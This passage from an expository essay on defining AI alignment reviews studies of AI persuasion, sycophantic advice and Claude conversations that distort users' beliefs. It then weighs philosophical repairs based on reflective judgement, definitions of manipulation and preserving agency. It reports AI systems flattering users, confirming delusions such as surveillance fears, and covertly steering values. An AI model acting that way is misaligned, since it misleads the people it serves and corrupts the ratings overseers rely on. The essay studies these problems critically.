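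Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. People's suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what it said was false. An evaluator who rated answers by how much she felt she had learned would therefore reward false information about as much as true information.

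The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

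One conversation thus has only a slight effect months later, but many people talk to AI systems every day. The earlier calculation, which added up tiny nudges over 10,000 steps, assumed that none of them wore off. If a weekly conversation moves someone by one point but a tenth of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total levels off near 10 points (1 ÷ 0.1). Whether frequent use produces a large lasting change depends on how fast the effect fades and whether the tenth conversation changes views as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave both questions to future research.

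The participants had also agreed to a paid study, and the AI was following instructions to persuade them. The results are therefore better evidence of what an operator could do with a persuasive system than of what an ordinary assistant does without such instructions.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conversations with AI can also correct mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, which found that talking with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 study by Lennart Luettgau and others, which found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet did.

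The earlier research on AI persuasion, including the conspiracy study, followed people for no more than two months. Given the large decline that Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months, it is uncertain how much of the conspiracy study's benefit would last. However, someone who has learned why a theory is false may remember that longer than they would remember an argument about government policy.

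In 2026 Costello and others reported that language models can also be effective at convincing people to believe conspiracy theories. The first study therefore doesn't show that talking with AI generally leads people towards the truth. What the AI argues for depends on who trains and instructs it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An AI system can distort someone's judgement by agreeing with them when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how such agreement affects people in conflict with someone else.

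In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined that they were the person describing it, and then read an AI response that either defended or criticised their supposed actions. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person describing the dispute to be in the wrong. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as justified for some participants and as unjustified for the others. Immediately afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

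| Flattering AI compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rating of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Willingness to repair the relationship meant being willing to apologise, try to make things better and change one's own behaviour. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain part of its effect.

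The experiments compared a flattering AI with a critical one and included no balanced adviser, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves rather than the flattering AI making them more confident. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had at least judged the person to be wrong. In people's own conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so it is unclear which group ended up with the better judgement. The researchers measured what people intended to do straight after the conversation and did not check whether they later apologised.

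Most people would prefer someone who defends them to someone instructed to condemn them, so the gap in ratings is not very surprising, and at 9% it is rather small. It is more worrying that users of the flattering AI called it objective or fair about as often as users of the critical AI described theirs that way. Those who were flattered seem to have thought they were getting an honest outside opinion.

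Flattery of this kind was common in real products at the time. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's users had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

### What happens in ordinary use

Experiments can measure how an exchange affects people, but not how often such exchanges happen. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for exchanges that might distort people's judgement. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mrinank Sharma had led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five AI assistants.

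The researchers define someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Losing a skill or following someone's advice doesn't count unless it has one of these effects. The researchers could seldom tell from transcripts what a user really values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. They compare this potential to that of a visit to a doctor, who has great influence over what patients believe and do but may use it entirely in their interest.

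A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims and those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

| Potential for distortion | Mild example | Severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude leaves a wrong statistic uncorrected | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
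| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for Claude's moral opinion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Where the potential for harm was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. It then wrote summaries, and the software grouped them so that the researchers could study common patterns without reading private conversations.

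Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

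Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by confirming what they already suspected, and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users saw technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait.

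Opus found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Opus found no signs of actual distortion of value judgements in this sample. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, since users may never realise what happened or may not return to mention it.

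Errors by the classifier could also make some of the rates too high. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, but by this measure a rating of severe counted as correct even when a person would have said moderate. If a category covers fewer than one conversation in a thousand, a few such errors could change the estimate a lot. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise, and expect other companies' assistants to have different rates.

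They also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the data can't show whether it came from the new models, a change in which users gave feedback, or a greater willingness to discuss personal problems.

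### When people approve of what misleads them

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations with signs of actual distortion, approval was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, and most users in the main sample who had acted on such beliefs went on believing them. Approval was well below average where value judgements or actions had been distorted, partly because the researchers often relied on users' regret to tell that a judgement or action had not been their own.

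Sharma and colleagues could not compare these ratings with those the same people would have given to a more careful answer. People who discuss their relationships may be more grateful for any help than people with a broken program, although the researchers report the same pattern within each subject area. Many people may also want someone else to decide for them, and still want this after thinking about it.

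Like the hidden error messages, such ratings are evidence against defining alignment as approval, but not against impact alignment if "we would judge" refers to people with the relevant information. A woman who was pleased when Claude agreed that her family was spying on her would presumably be horrified to learn that nobody was. Christiano's definition distinguishes seeking her approval from trying to help her, but it is still vague when a person's wishes conflict. For example, people who ask "am I crazy?" may want both the truth and reassurance.

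Developers learn least from user ratings when an AI system has most successfully distorted users' beliefs or judgement. A user who regrets a message can give it a thumbs-down, which the developer can investigate, but a user who is happily convinced of something false gives a thumbs-up, so the developer sees no sign of a problem.

A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce this pattern. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then selected the highest-scoring ones. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much, so the reward model didn't strongly encourage such answers or protect users from them.

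### Defending a choice one didn't make

People may not have a firm judgement for an AI to change, as Kanwal and Tran argued about preferences. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of faces, asked which they preferred and secretly swapped some of the choices. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Many gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. In similar experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between 33% and 50% of the changes. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness.

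Wu tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped in the kind of comparison that developers use in RLHF. Fifty online participants read pairs of AI answers, chose the better answer in each pair, and had to justify their choice on the next page. Four times for each participant, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

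This result suggests developers should be careful about treating raters' explanations as evidence of why they made a choice. It has less bearing on the choices themselves. Wu argues that undetected swaps corrupt the training data, but participants had already chosen when he swapped the answers, so a normal rating system would have recorded their choices correctly. Participants also had no chance to compare the two answers again, and may have forgotten which was which or been reluctant to complain. When questioned after the task, some described swaps they had not objected to at the time.

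Wu also reviews an experiment in which people chose between faces and the experimenters then swapped their choices. The participants tended to carry the false preference into later choices. In another that he reviews, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. If this also happens with AI answers, a system that misreported a user's earlier decisions to her could change her later ones. Wu did not test whether his own swaps had this effect.

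The same rater may also be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people also changes whose opinions count, so some of this difference may reflect real disagreement between the raters who were removed and those who remained. Still, any attempt to show that an AI has changed someone's standard has to allow for how much that person's ratings vary without the AI.

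AI judges are not an obvious replacement for human judges. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine models each accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the worst accepted it 33% of the time. When he reported their choice correctly but pressed them to give it up, they usually did, at a median rate of 91.4% among the 13 models for which the test was sound.

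### Beliefs, values and standards

The experiments on people mainly measured beliefs and opinions on particular questions. Jakesch and colleagues measured what people thought of social media, and Cheng and colleagues measured how far people thought they were in the right. Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies, which can change because people learn new facts or come to care about different things. Support shifted more when people heard more factual claims, which suggests that much of the shift came from changes in belief, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure people's values separately.

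There is much less evidence about values. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ethan Landes and others in which AI advice changed people's moral stance. Its title says that people defer to such advice, "but not blindly". But people can change their minds about a moral question without changing the general principles they use to answer such questions. Someone may decide that a lie was wrong because an AI pointed out that it hurt a person she already cared about. In the study of Claude, researchers could identify users who left moral judgements to it, but they analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether those users' values changed over time.

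None of these studies measured whether using an AI changes the standards people use to judge AI systems, although Mitelut and colleagues' argument depends most on this kind of change. Cheng and colleagues come closest, since their participants rated flattering answers higher, but people may have liked flattery just as much before the experiment. Similarly, the thumbs-up that Claude received shows that it met users' standards, but not where those standards came from.

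If standards did change, the effects could extend beyond ratings. Voudouris and colleagues point out that developers also rely on human judgement to select training data, audit finished systems and supervise them in use. People who had got used to flattery could set a lower standard at each of these stages.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to a flattering assistant, a candid one or none for several months, and asking them all to rate the same set of unfamiliar answers before the trial, immediately after it and six months later. The answers would have to come from other systems and concern subjects the participants had never discussed with their assistant, so that new beliefs about those subjects could not explain the result. If the people with the flattering assistant came to rate flattery more highly than the other groups did, their standard for judging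 answers would have changed.

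## Can the definitions be repaired by asking what people would judge on reflection?

Even if a trial showed that flattering assistants change people's standards, someone would still have to decide whether the new standards were worse. A definition of alignment based on human judgement therefore needs a way to tell which influences spoil that judgement. A common proposal is to use reflective judgement, or what a person would judge with better information, more time and no undue influence.

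### Can a well-meaning AI corrupt people's values?

In the discussion of Christiano's 2018 definition, Wei Dai argued that an AI system could damage people's values while sincerely trying to help them. It might give them so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that they could no longer get sensible answers from their moral ideas. It might invent pleasures they couldn't resist, such as far more powerful versions of social media and video games. Or someone might ask it for help with a moral question and get an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

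Dai compared human values to an image classifier, which can work well on pictures like those in its training data and fail absurdly on others. Another participant asked how a person's values could be wrong about themselves. Dai answered that values probably make sense only within a small range of circumstances. Outside that range, people's reactions may be close to random, and it would be odd to call them their real values. Rohin Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions are unreliable. Dai accepted that this helps, but pointed out that reasoning and intuition can go wrong in the same direction. He doubted that explicit reasoning would protect people against a powerful system searching for ways around it.

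In Christiano's preferred description of the problem, society's values will change over time, and people have preferences about how they change. A student might want her political views to develop through reading and debate but not through flattery. An AI trying to do what she wants would take that preference into account.

Dai replied that this assumes there is no truth about values. Mathematicians have preferences about how their mathematical beliefs change, but they also want those beliefs to be true, and they prefer certain methods because they think those methods lead to the truth. If values are like this, the student could change her views in exactly the way she preferred and still end up with the wrong ones. Dai didn't claim to know that such truths exist, only that nobody can yet rule them out.

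He gave the example of a user who wants to discover her true values by some method and asks an AI for help. The AI can check whether she really wants to use the method. If there is a truth about values, it could also work out whether the method is likely to succeed, and warn her if not. Christiano thought that whether such a truth exists made little difference to what developers should build. He argued that people can be mistaken about their own preferences, since these may depend on facts they don't know. A helper who failed to mention something that would completely change the user's mind would be mistaken about what she wanted, whether or not moral truths exist.

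In this exchange, Christiano explained that "what H wants" means some idealised version of H's wants, which is hard to define, rather than whatever H wants at the moment. Dai had missed this, and warned that other readers would too unless Christiano added an adjective. Christiano's definition therefore already relies on something like reflective judgement, and any problem with that idea makes the definition vaguer. This vagueness is a limited problem because the definition allows an aligned system to be wrong about what H wants.

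Dai and Christiano also disagreed about how much value corruption matters. Dai thought the existential risk from well-meaning AI that corrupts people's values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived fairly soon. Christiano estimated that work on value corruption was worth about a tenth as much as work on motivation. Neither based his estimate on measurements. Christiano thought that people who cared about the problem could mostly protect themselves once they had aligned AI. In an extreme case, someone could reflect in isolation for as long as she liked while AI systems looked after her resources. He saw the main obstacle as most people not caring how their values change. Dai answered that this indifference gives the designers of AI systems more influence over people's values, and that persuading a few designers to be careful would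 be easier than persuading everyone else.

### Telling the system to leave its operator's mind alone

People who don't want an AI to manipulate them could perhaps just tell it not to. Mitelut debated this in 2024 with Seth Herd, a researcher who favours AI systems that follow instructions. Mitelut argued that an AI under enough pressure to satisfy people's intention will eventually change the intention if it is too hard to satisfy. Herd replied that any working solution to intent alignment has to stop the system from deliberately doing this, and that a system that understood the concept of manipulation could obey a rule against it.

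Mitelut objected that intent is one of the most complicated concepts, because genes, upbringing, psychology and culture all shape what people intend. Herd answered that the system would not need to work out anyone's true intent. It would have to understand manipulation well enough to avoid it, follow its operator's instructions, and check with her when it was unsure what she meant.

Herd is right that avoiding something doesn't require a complete theory of it, since most people can avoid bullying their colleagues without being able to define bullying. His rule would also stop the assistant who spent an afternoon talking H out of oranges. But it applies only to changes the system makes on purpose, so it would not have protected the Italian teacher. Checking with her would not have helped either, because she was happy with her evenings of television.

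Banning every change to people's intentions would rule out tutoring and much other useful help, so the rule has to ban manipulation specifically, and that requires at least a rough account of what manipulation is.

### Definitions of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues found that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The table applies these elements to three earlier examples, on the assumption that the system in charge of the valley's water planned its news campaign.

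| Element | Slanted news about the marsh | True warning about mosquitoes | Television for the Italian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive: the influence helps the system score well | Yes | Yes, because draining the marsh is cheap | Yes, if it learns from her ratings |
| Intent: the system plans to have the influence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Yes | No, if it argues openly | Unclear, because it isn't trying to change her |
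| Harm: the person ends up worse off | Yes, by the residents' original values | No, if draining prevents the disease | Yes, by her original aim |

An incentive to change what people believe does not make a system manipulative, since even a good mathematics tutor has one. A system could also manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive to do so. Developers can still use incentives to predict where manipulation is likely to appear, and Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause much of it.

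Leaving out intent makes a definition too broad. A system that is still learning may try actions at random, and a single one can be covert, harmful and well rewarded without being part of any consistent pattern. But a definition that includes intent is hard to apply, because researchers don't agree on how to detect intent in an AI system. One legal-style definition requires that the system had alternatives, foresaw the result and benefited from it. Researchers would then have to find out what the system expected to happen, which is difficult with a language model.

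Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call a system's influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows but doesn't agree. It is unclear, though, how much she has to know. Hardly anyone understands how a recommender system chooses what to show, so on a demanding standard nearly all recommendations would be covert. Telling the truth doesn't rule out manipulation either. Someone who wants to stop you from boarding a plane can tell you about several real, recent crashes.

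Harm raises the most serious difficulty in repairing impact alignment. To decide whether the news campaign harmed the residents, we have to know whether to go by the values they had before it or those they have now, which is the question the definition of manipulation was supposed to settle. Leaving harm out of the definition would avoid this circularity, but would also classify some beneficial influence as manipulation because it bypasses people's reasoning. For example, far more people register as organ donors when registration is the default, partly because changing a default takes effort.

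The examples suggest that intent and covertness are the most useful elements for this repair, because they don't require deciding first which values are right. A rule against deliberate, hidden influence would prohibit the slanted news and permit the open warning about mosquitoes, but it would not cover the teacher's case.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people how they want a system to influence them. A social media company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on its site next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This puts Christiano's idea about preferences over change into practice. However, companies may not want to act on the answers, and the system may already have influenced what users say.

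### The ideal adviser

A definition could appeal to the judgement people would reach if nothing had misled them, instead of listing bad influences. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives some reasons to trust such a judgement. A thirsty man will stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learns it contains poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged will change his mind if he learns the man is the defence attorney. In both cases, better information appears to improve what the person wants.

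Full-information theories of a person's good generalise from cases like these. Norlin (1995) summarises them as holding that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the different lives she could lead. Philosophers call this better-informed self her ideal adviser.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea for AI, called coherent extrapolated volition. Suppose you want a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and you choose box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense you wanted box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of want "volition". To extrapolate people's volition, a system would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that cohere,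 meaning those that these improved people would broadly agree on.

Yudkowsky meant this as a goal for a superintelligent system, not as a definition of alignment, but it suggests a way to read Hubinger's phrase "we would judge". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this general type because human values are too complex to specify easily.

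Reflective judgement handles the marsh example well because it can rule out manipulation without making every earlier opinion binding. Residents who knew about the birds, and about the campaign to turn people against the marsh, would probably object to both the draining and the news. If mosquitoes really were spreading a disease, they would know that too, and might agree that the marsh had to be drained.

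### Would the adviser be someone worth listening to?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that full-information theories cannot produce a single adviser. A person's outlook changes over her life, so she has many possible informed selves, and they may give conflicting advice. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, agrees that there are too many ideal selves, and proposes that people assess these selves' advice from their own actual standpoint. This may be sensible for someone making up her own mind, but it is less useful for judging an AI system that has influenced her, because it leaves the final decision to the person whose judgement is in doubt.

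Sobel also doubted that an adviser could know what every possible life is like. Growing up in an Amish community, for instance, may partly consist in not knowing much about the alternatives, and an adviser who remembered several other lives could not have that experience. She might live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would then have to recover all the memories at once and compare lives she had valued in incompatible ways. And if she became vastly more capable than her ordinary self, she might regard ordinary life as we would regard life after severe brain damage, and advise that it wasn't worth living.

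Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the adviser's opinions may have no authority over the person she advises. Learning everything could change someone's character, and she may not want to become that person. A shy, loyal woman might discover that her informed self was bold and ruthless, and see no reason to take its advice. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals should count among the motives that make someone who she is. The woman's ideal of loyalty would then influence what her informed self recommends. This makes the adviser less alien, but an AI that changed the woman's ideals would also change what her adviser recommends.

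Carlsmith (2021) develops a similar worry in *On the limits of idealized values*. He supposes that an ideal version of himself might need a brain the size of a galaxy to have full information. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. It can't explain why to Carlsmith, and it says the patterns probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake, and he has no obvious way to tell whether it has understood something important or has stopped being anything like him.

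These objections are strongest against an adviser who knows everything. An AI system that plans someone's evenings doesn't need one. For most everyday decisions, it would be enough to ask what that person would think after learning the main facts and sleeping on it, which a friend could often guess well.

### Two orders of reflection

More modest forms of reflection can still lead to different places depending on the order in which someone considers things. An example adapted from Carlsmith shows how. A man called Giovanni finds three claims plausible:

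- (a) It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you in order to save an expensive suit.
- (b) It is acceptable to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- (c) There is no morally important difference between these two cases.

He can't consistently believe all three. He is certain of (a) and finds (b) and (c) equally convincing, at 6 out of 10 each. He decides to live by either (b) or (c) for a year before making up his mind, and whichever he lives by becomes 2 points more convincing.

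| Order | After one year | Claim he rejects | Where he ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with (c) | (c) at 8, (b) at 6 | (b) | He gives away most of his spare money |
| Starts with (b) | (b) at 8, (c) at 6 | (c) | He spends it on his family and himself |

If he starts with (c), he supports a charity, meets some of the people it has helped, and comes to see his old spending as selfish. If he starts with (b), he looks after the people close to him and comes to think these ties matter morally. In both cases he considers the same claims, nobody lies to him, and his final beliefs are consistent. He will probably also be glad he went about it as he did.

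If Giovanni were more patient, he could spend a year on each claim before rejecting either. Both would then stand at 8, so he would still have to choose between them. More reflection can remove the effect of the order in which he considers the claims without settling which one to reject.

An AI system that helped Giovanni reflect could determine his conclusion just by recommending which claim to try first. It would not have to say anything false, and he would have no reason to complain afterwards. Reflective judgement therefore can't serve as an independent check on a system that guides the reflection.

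### Who chooses how to reflect?

A defender could say that some ways of reflecting are better than others. Carlsmith considers three grounds for choosing between them and finds problems with each.

We might choose a way of reflecting that is best for everyone, whatever they value. The most promising candidate is to ask what people would judge if they knew all the relevant facts, but someone could know these and still not know which of their convictions to give up. Adding requirements such as empathy or calm brings in further value judgements. Carlsmith asks why we should trust what someone thinks when calm rather than when agitated.

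Letting each person choose how to reflect also has problems, because people can be as undecided about that as about anything else, and they can choose badly. Someone might prefer a method that protects his present beliefs from new evidence. If his preference determines which method is right, his choice can't be called a mistake.

It would be circular to use the method each person would choose after reflecting properly, because we would first have to know what counts as reflecting properly. A person's approval of the method after using it isn't enough either. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing, just as the valley's residents were content with the slanted news.

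Carlsmith also discusses a test for telling insight from "mind-hacking". If a technique could have convinced you of anything, its success gives you little reason to believe what it convinced you of. A flashing pattern that could turn anyone into an egoist or an altruist would fail this test. But some harmless influences might fail it too, since most people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there. Some influences that pass may still be bad. Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists without containing any false statements. An altruist who knows this can't tell by reflection whether to read it, because he disapproves of the change now but would approve of it afterwards.

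Carlsmith accepts that different methods of reflection might nearly always lead to the same conclusions, and that even without complete agreement there may be a good deal of overlap. He thinks hardly any of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. When a person's possible selves disagree, he concludes, she has to decide which of them to listen to, and so partly creates her values instead of discovering them.

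Yudkowsky's proposal already allows for some of this, because it acts only on wishes that cohere. The more people's extrapolated wishes differ, the less guidance it gives.

### Influences older than AI

Comparing people's judgement with what it was before they used AI is a limited repair, because that earlier judgement wasn't free of distortion either. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examined a common distortion in which people lose interest in things they can't have, often without realising why, like the fox in the fable that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster calls the results adaptive preferences. A woman who grew up where no school admitted girls, for example, may sincerely say that she never wanted an education.

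An AI system that protected her original preferences would also protect this one, even if she would have loved reading once someone taught her.

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those people form by learning or by deliberately shaping their own character. Someone who has tried both city and country life and come to prefer the country has learned something, and is unlikely to change her mind just because she could move back. An adaptive preference, however, tends to disappear when the missing option becomes available. Elster also argues that if someone is free both to do something and not to do it, she can't want to do it out of necessity.

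This suggests a practical test for some of the changes AI might cause. The teacher's system could reserve her a place in an Italian class, arrange for a friend to go with her, and see whether she still preferred television. If she went and enjoyed it, her preference had probably adapted to a narrower life. The test would be less informative if she stayed at home, because she might have lost the confidence to go. It also doesn't help with the marsh, where the system changed people's opinions without first taking away any of their options.

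Evolution is a much older influence. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare it to a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learn you have taken the pill, the belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, so our holding them is poor evidence that they are correct.

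Some of these arguments cast doubt on particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of favouring our own species. Reflective judgement can take them into account, since a well-informed person would know where her desire for revenge came from and might give it less weight. A broader argument casts doubt on all our values. If it succeeded, reflection would have no sound starting point, and neither would our choice of a method for reflecting. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not avoid the problem, because our reasons for choosing that instruction would also rest on suspect values.

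Dale and Saad regard all such arguments as highly controversial, and the sweeping ones as arguably the least plausible, and they do not claim that this argument succeeds. But they think even an unsound argument matters if it changes how an AI behaves. If developers asked a system to reflect on human values, it might find the argument convincing and abandon the values the developers wanted it to keep. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, based on giving several moral views influence instead of relying on one.

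The philosopher Sharon Street responds to the problem by arguing that moral facts depend on people's own attitudes, so there is no separate truth that evolution could have caused us to miss. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette, since nobody thinks that people with different customs would be wrong about table manners.

But if there is no truth about values for evolution to miss, it seems AI can't lead people away from the truth either. Dai saw this consequence in Christiano's description of the problem. If people just have preferences about how their values change, the values they end up with are still theirs even when the change goes badly, so the loss may seem less serious.

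Christiano's view has a good answer to this. The residents don't have to believe their love of the marsh is objectively correct to object to a system that secretly destroys it. They can object because they love the marsh and don't want anyone to deceive them. They have no similar complaint against evolution, which did not replace values they already had. This explains why people may want to resist some influences even if there is no moral truth, but it relies on what they value now. On this view, the woman whom no school would admit has no reason to question her lack of interest in education unless she already cares how she came to have it.

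### What each repair has to assume

The different repairs work in different cases.

| Repair | Where it works best | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Follow people's preferences about how they change | People who have thought about which influences they welcome | Nobody has already distorted those preferences |
| Forbid deliberate, hidden influence | The slanted news, or talking H out of oranges | Someone can detect intent and decide how much people need to know |
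| Ask an ideal adviser | Decisions that depend on mistakes about facts | One way of reflecting is best, and its result has authority over the actual person |
| Go by what different reasonable ways of reflecting agree on | Deception and other serious harms | There is enough agreement, and someone can say which ways are reasonable |

The last repair is the most defensible, because it does not require a perfect adviser or a single correct order of reflection. It still needs the rule against hidden influence, because otherwise the system could produce agreement by secretly steering everyone's reflection. We could then call a system impact aligned if it does nothing that people would judge to be bad under almost any reasonable way of reflecting that the system has not secretly guided.

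The repaired definition rules out the campaign against the marsh and allows an open warning about a real disease. It probably counts against the teacher's evenings of television if she would be dismayed to learn how she had drifted away from Italian, but some reasonable versions of her might decide they had found something they liked better. It gives no answer about Giovanni's money. The definition is therefore still vague in some cases, and it isn't meant to settle disputes that reflection leaves open.

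Reflective judgement is also harder to measure than a rating. Nobody can observe what people would conclude after years of thought, and if an AI predicts it, someone has to check the prediction. Developers could get some evidence by giving evaluators a week instead of three minutes, showing them what the system left out, letting independent critics argue with them, and varying the order in which they hear the arguments. A rating that held up under these conditions would be better evidence of reflective judgement than a quick thumbs-up. If the verdict changed with the order of the arguments, developers would know not to train a system on it.

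## What do critics propose in place of intent and judgement?

Reflective judgement still makes a human verdict the final test, even if nobody has given that verdict yet. Some critics would measure an AI system by other standards, such as the goals it leaves people able to reach or the duties of its role. Changing the standard is worthwhile only if the new one is harder to get wrong or harder for a system to tamper with.

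### Keeping people's goals within reach

Mitelut and colleagues argue that intent-aligned systems will erode people's agency, and they propose in *Position* that systems should explicitly aim to preserve it. A system would estimate what a person will still be able to pursue after each possible action, not only how she will rate that action. In their 2023 preprint, they say that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to make these estimates.

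In a simple version of the idea, a person has several goals she might pursue. Having goal *i* open to her is worth *v*ᵢ now and will be worth *v*ᵢ(*a*) after the system takes action *a*.

value of available goals: *A*(*a*) = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ(*a*)

value of lost goals: *L*(*a*) = Σᵢ max(0, *v*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ(*a*))

combined objective: choose the action with the highest *A*(*a*) − λ*L*(*a*)

The number λ sets the penalty for losses. Without this penalty, a large gain in one goal could offset the loss of another. The table uses invented numbers for the Italian teacher, whose system can leave her alone, put on the crime series or book the class.

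| Action | Speaking Italian | Seeing friends | Quiet evenings | *A* | *L* | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Crime series | 2 | 3 | 12 | 17 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Italian class | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 15.5 | 14 |

With no penalty, the crime series scores highest because her quiet evenings become so enjoyable that they outweigh what she loses. With λ at 0.5, the class scores highest. With λ at 2, the system does nothing for her, because even the class takes away one of her quiet evenings. The class scores highest only if λ is between 0.2 and 1, and the formula provides no basis for choosing a value in that range.

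The penalty also doesn't rule out any loss entirely. An action beats doing nothing whenever its total gains exceed 1 + λ times its total losses. If the series made her quiet evenings worth 14 instead of 12, it would win again even with λ at 0.5. A developer could forbid all losses, but then the system could never book the class.

Somebody also has to supply the values. If the teacher does, the system can change them, which again raises the choice between her original and present values. A measure based on original values would record a loss when a gambler stops caring about casinos, while one based on present values would miss the teacher's loss once she stopped caring about Italian. If developers decided which goals are worthwhile, the measure would depend on their judgement instead of hers.

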